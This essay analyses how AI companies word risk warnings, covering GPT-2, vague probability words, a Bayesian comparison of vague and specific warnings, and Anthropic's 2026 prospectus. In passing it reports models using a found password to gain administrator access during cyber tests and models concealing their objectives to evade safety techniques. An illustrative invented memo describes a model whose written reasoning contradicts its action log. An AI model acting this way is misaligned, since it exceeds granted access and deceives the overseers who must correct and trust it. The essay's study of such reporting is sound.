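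The outcome doesn't fully settle the dispute, because the lack of known misuse could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay helped, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The students' copy makes it less likely that the delay helped, since anyone who wanted the full model's abilities could have had them from August. On this evidence, OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2 itself, though it had acknowledged that it might be wrong.

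The phrase "too dangerous to release" leaves out what the harm is, what "release" means and how long the model should stay private. With GPT-2, release meant letting people download the model, which a developer can't undo. Anthropic withheld general access to Claude Mythos Preview, a service it could switch off, but let selected organisations use it. In November 2026, Axios's sources doubted that certain internal models could ever go to customers safely, and several retellings left out the disagreement among the sources.

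GPT-2 also gave sceptics a reason to dismiss later warnings, much as Kent feared that a writer who mentions too many trivial possibilities will make his readers less attentive. The comparison is weak for Mythos Preview because Anthropic counted working exploits and UK AISI ran its own tests, while OpenAI never measured how much harm GPT-2 could do. Anyone who thinks Anthropic raised a false alarm has to dispute those results.

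### "Low" and "very low" risk

Vague reassurance causes as much trouble as vague alarm. Anthropic has repeatedly rated the catastrophic risks from its models as low. In its October 2025 report on sabotage, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4 very low but not negligible. A company that uses these words is claiming the danger is small enough to go ahead, but readers can't tell how small without a number.

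The words people use for everyday odds become misleading when the possible harm is extremely large. A 1% chance counts as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and Kent's nearest term was "almost certainly not". But a 1% chance of killing everyone alive is equivalent, on average, to more than 80 million deaths, and no regulator would accept that from a power station. Budescu and colleagues cite Patt and Schrag's finding that people read the same probability word differently depending on how severe the event is.

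Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The frameworks used terms like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company stated its limit as a probability and an amount of harm, outsiders could see when it raised the limit.

A "low" rating usually covers one model, while people are often more interested in the total risk from all models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate can be consistent with his company's ratings. If each of 50 frontier models added an independent 0.5% risk, each could reasonably be rated "low", and the combined risk would be about 22%. The number of models and the 0.5% are invented, and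 Anthropic has not presented its ratings this way.

Readers can misjudge these ratings in either direction. In the climate experiment, about half of the people without the IPCC's table thought that even the lowest plausible value for "very unlikely" was above 10%. A company that says "very low" may therefore frighten some readers more than it intended. Others will conclude that the model is safe and may miss a qualification such as "higher than for previous models", which Anthropic has attached to several recent ratings. That qualification shows that the risk has risen, but not how many more increases would make it unacceptable.

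### How far a warning should move its reader

A reader who can't tell exactly what a warning means can still ask how often its author would have given it if nothing were wrong. Suppose, using invented rates, that the boards of two companies each receive 1,000 worrying findings from their staff over several years, and that 5% of each board's findings, or 50, turn out to involve a serious danger. Staff at the first company give vague warnings for 80% of the serious findings and 40% of the harmless ones. Staff at the second give only specific warnings that someone can check, for 50% of the serious findings and 2% of the harmless ones.

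| | Vague warnings | Specific warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given for the 50 serious findings | 40 | 25 |
| Given for the 950 harmless findings | 380 | 19 |
| Chance that a warning is serious | 9.5% | 57% |
| Serious findings with no warning | 10 | 25 |

Before any warning, the board should put the chance that a finding is serious at 5%. Staff are only twice as likely to give a vague warning when a finding is serious as when it isn't, so a vague warning raises that chance to about 9.5%. A specific warning raises it to about 57%, because staff are 25 times as likely to give one when the finding is serious.

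A vague warning still nearly doubles the probability that a finding is serious, which may be enough to justify an investigation when the possible harm is enormous. A board that listened only to specific warnings would never hear about half of the serious findings, since people often become worried before they have anything checkable to report. Listening to vague warnings brings 380 false alarms instead of 19, but the board can reduce the burden by asking for details before deciding on larger steps.

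People who dismiss a warning as hype are claiming that the company would have said the same thing anyway. If it gave vague warnings for 80% of harmless findings as well as 80% of serious ones, a warning would leave the probability that a finding is serious at 5%. A company can answer this charge by showing that it sometimes looks for a danger and reports that it didn't find one, as Anthropic did when it placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for new biological weapons.

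### Secrecy and uncertainty

A warning may be vague for good reasons. The details that would convince a reader may also help someone cause the harm, as with biological weapons. Researchers call this an information hazard. Details can also identify an employee who speaks in confidence, because only a few people may have seen a particular transcript.

The need to keep dangerous methods secret explains only some of the vagueness. A company can publish how often a model succeeded, how many attempts it made and how an earlier model performed without revealing any dangerous method. Publishing how often models write false accounts of their reasoning would help an attacker very little. When details must stay secret, a body like UK AISI can examine the evidence and report whether it supports the claim.

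A warning may also be vague because its author doesn't know how large the risk is. Budescu notes that people avoid exact numbers partly so as not to imply more precision than the evidence allows. Estimates of extinction risk can't be based on a record of past extinctions, so 12% is hardly better founded than "a serious possibility". People with different estimates can also sign the same statement if it uses words instead of numbers, which can be useful if they agree on what to do.

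Kent's experience shows why a range is more useful than a vague phrase, even when forecasters can't be precise. His colleagues could agree on "serious possibility" because the phrase hid their disagreement, so their readers had no idea that some of them thought an attack unlikely. A range such as "Our estimates run from 20% to 80%" is honest about the uncertainty and lets readers see that the forecasters need to keep debating the question.

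### Anthropic's prospectus and the charge of hype

Commercial interest is a less flattering explanation for vague wording, but there is a good case for it. A frightening description makes a product seem powerful, and if it is also vague, nobody can show that it is false. Warnings may also encourage regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Companies benefit from vague reassurance too, because they can't easily break their word if they never define "low" risk.

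Powerful people have dismissed the companies' warnings on grounds like these. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, President Trump called their concerns "a hoax", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a "distraction". Chinese state media described an Anthropic announcement as "a response to Chinese competition", but conceded that AI needed monitoring. These critics have their own interests. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips that AI companies would buy more slowly if they slowed AI development.

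Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, gives some idea of how the company describes the danger when it must persuade investors and satisfy lawyers. In the public version, dated October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern.

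The State of AI, a website, argues that readers should take the prospectus more seriously than Anthropic's earlier statements. It says that talk of existential risk had done the company little harm and had helped its brand, whereas a company can be legally liable for the risk factors it discloses to shareholders.

Shareholders may sue over a serious risk that a company left out, but have little reason to sue over one that it disclosed but that never happened. Amodei had warned of human extinction for years, so leaving it out would have looked strange. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included the sentence whether or not the danger was real. If they would have included it in 95% of cases where the danger was serious and 90% of cases where it was harmless, a reader who thought there was a 5% chance of serious danger should raise that estimate only to about 5.3%.

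The length of the risk section is also poor evidence, because many of its pages cover ordinary matters such as competition, computing contracts and a dispute with the Pentagon. Newspapers emphasized its 93 or 94 pages, and the 80 of 261 pages about risk in the leaked September draft. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, on how common long lists of risks are.

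The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, played down the danger considerably, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He worries a great deal about AI, so he may have wanted stronger language than most readers would. Still, the wording he describes looks more like legal caution than advertising, because a company that used extinction mainly to advertise its power would probably dwell on the subject.

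He also says that Anthropic's central plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He finds this more awkward, because investors are then paying partly for self-improvement, one of the dangers Anthropic warns about. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors' money to compete in building more autonomous AI even though it admitted that its safety work might fall behind.

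The narrower admissions are better evidence than the sentence about humanity. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks. Someone with access to the records could check both statements.

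According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Safety is one of Anthropic's main selling points, so this admission is hard to explain as marketing, although lawyers might have insisted on it. Anthropic also doubted whether any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

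Some investors read the warning in Anthropic's IPO filing as one about their money. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the more immediate issue was whether "model misbehavior" would stop AI companies from growing. That is a reasonable concern for a shareholder, and Anthropic's wording allows that reading. A director or regulator would need to know what the models did wrong and how often.

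Commercial and legal interests explain much of how Anthropic words its warnings, but they don't show that the dangers are invented. A company may have a selfish reason to say something true, so readers still have to look at the evidence.

### How the public responds to talk of extinction

Another political criticism is that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harm or as a benefit. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

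People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants overall were much more concerned about present harms. These results give little support to the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, at least as a claim about individual opinions. But legislators have limited time, so a hearing on extinction could still take the place of a hearing on discrimination even if voters care about both.

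Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about AI, not trust in the companies that issue warnings, and a headline in an experiment influences people much less than years of news. Their study and the climate experiments used members of the public, and none of these experiments tested how regulators or company directors respond. Those readers may interpret warnings better because they can ask questions, or worse because they see so many. The CIA's survey of policy officials is the nearest equivalent, and its results do not suggest that experience in government makes people agree on what a phrase means.

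### What a usable warning contains

A director or regulator can act on a warning that identifies the system, the test, the result, a comparison, the remaining uncertainty and the action its author wants. UK AISI's finding about Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks covers most of these, including the test conditions and the rate for an earlier model. The press accounts of the Q* letter name a project and a rough level of mathematics but don't explain the danger.

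A memo about hidden reasoning, the subject of the Axios report, could meet the same standard. The details here are invented:

> An internal model, running without its product safeguards, completed 2,000 ordinary coding tasks for employees. In 14 of them (0.7%), its written reasoning contradicted the log of its actions. The previous model did this in 2 of 2,000 tasks. The new model's true rate is probably between 0.4% and 1.2%. Nobody has tested the new model on longer tasks. The testers ask the board to keep the model away from security code until an outside team has repeated the test.

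The memo reveals no dangerous method and doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. A sceptical director can ask to see the 14 cases. The comparison helps her judge whether the problem is new, and the statement about longer tasks keeps her from assuming that 0.7% applies everywhere. The request matters because people who agree on the evidence might still disagree about whether to stop training altogether or improve the monitor.

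No test can give a rate for human extinction, so a warning about it can't fully meet this standard. But the writer can meet it for the finding, then list the further steps that would lead to extinction, with a rough probability for each. For example, if extinction would require four more steps, each with an even chance given the ones before it, the estimated risk is about 6%. A reader who thinks the risk is far lower can then say which step they think is unlikely.
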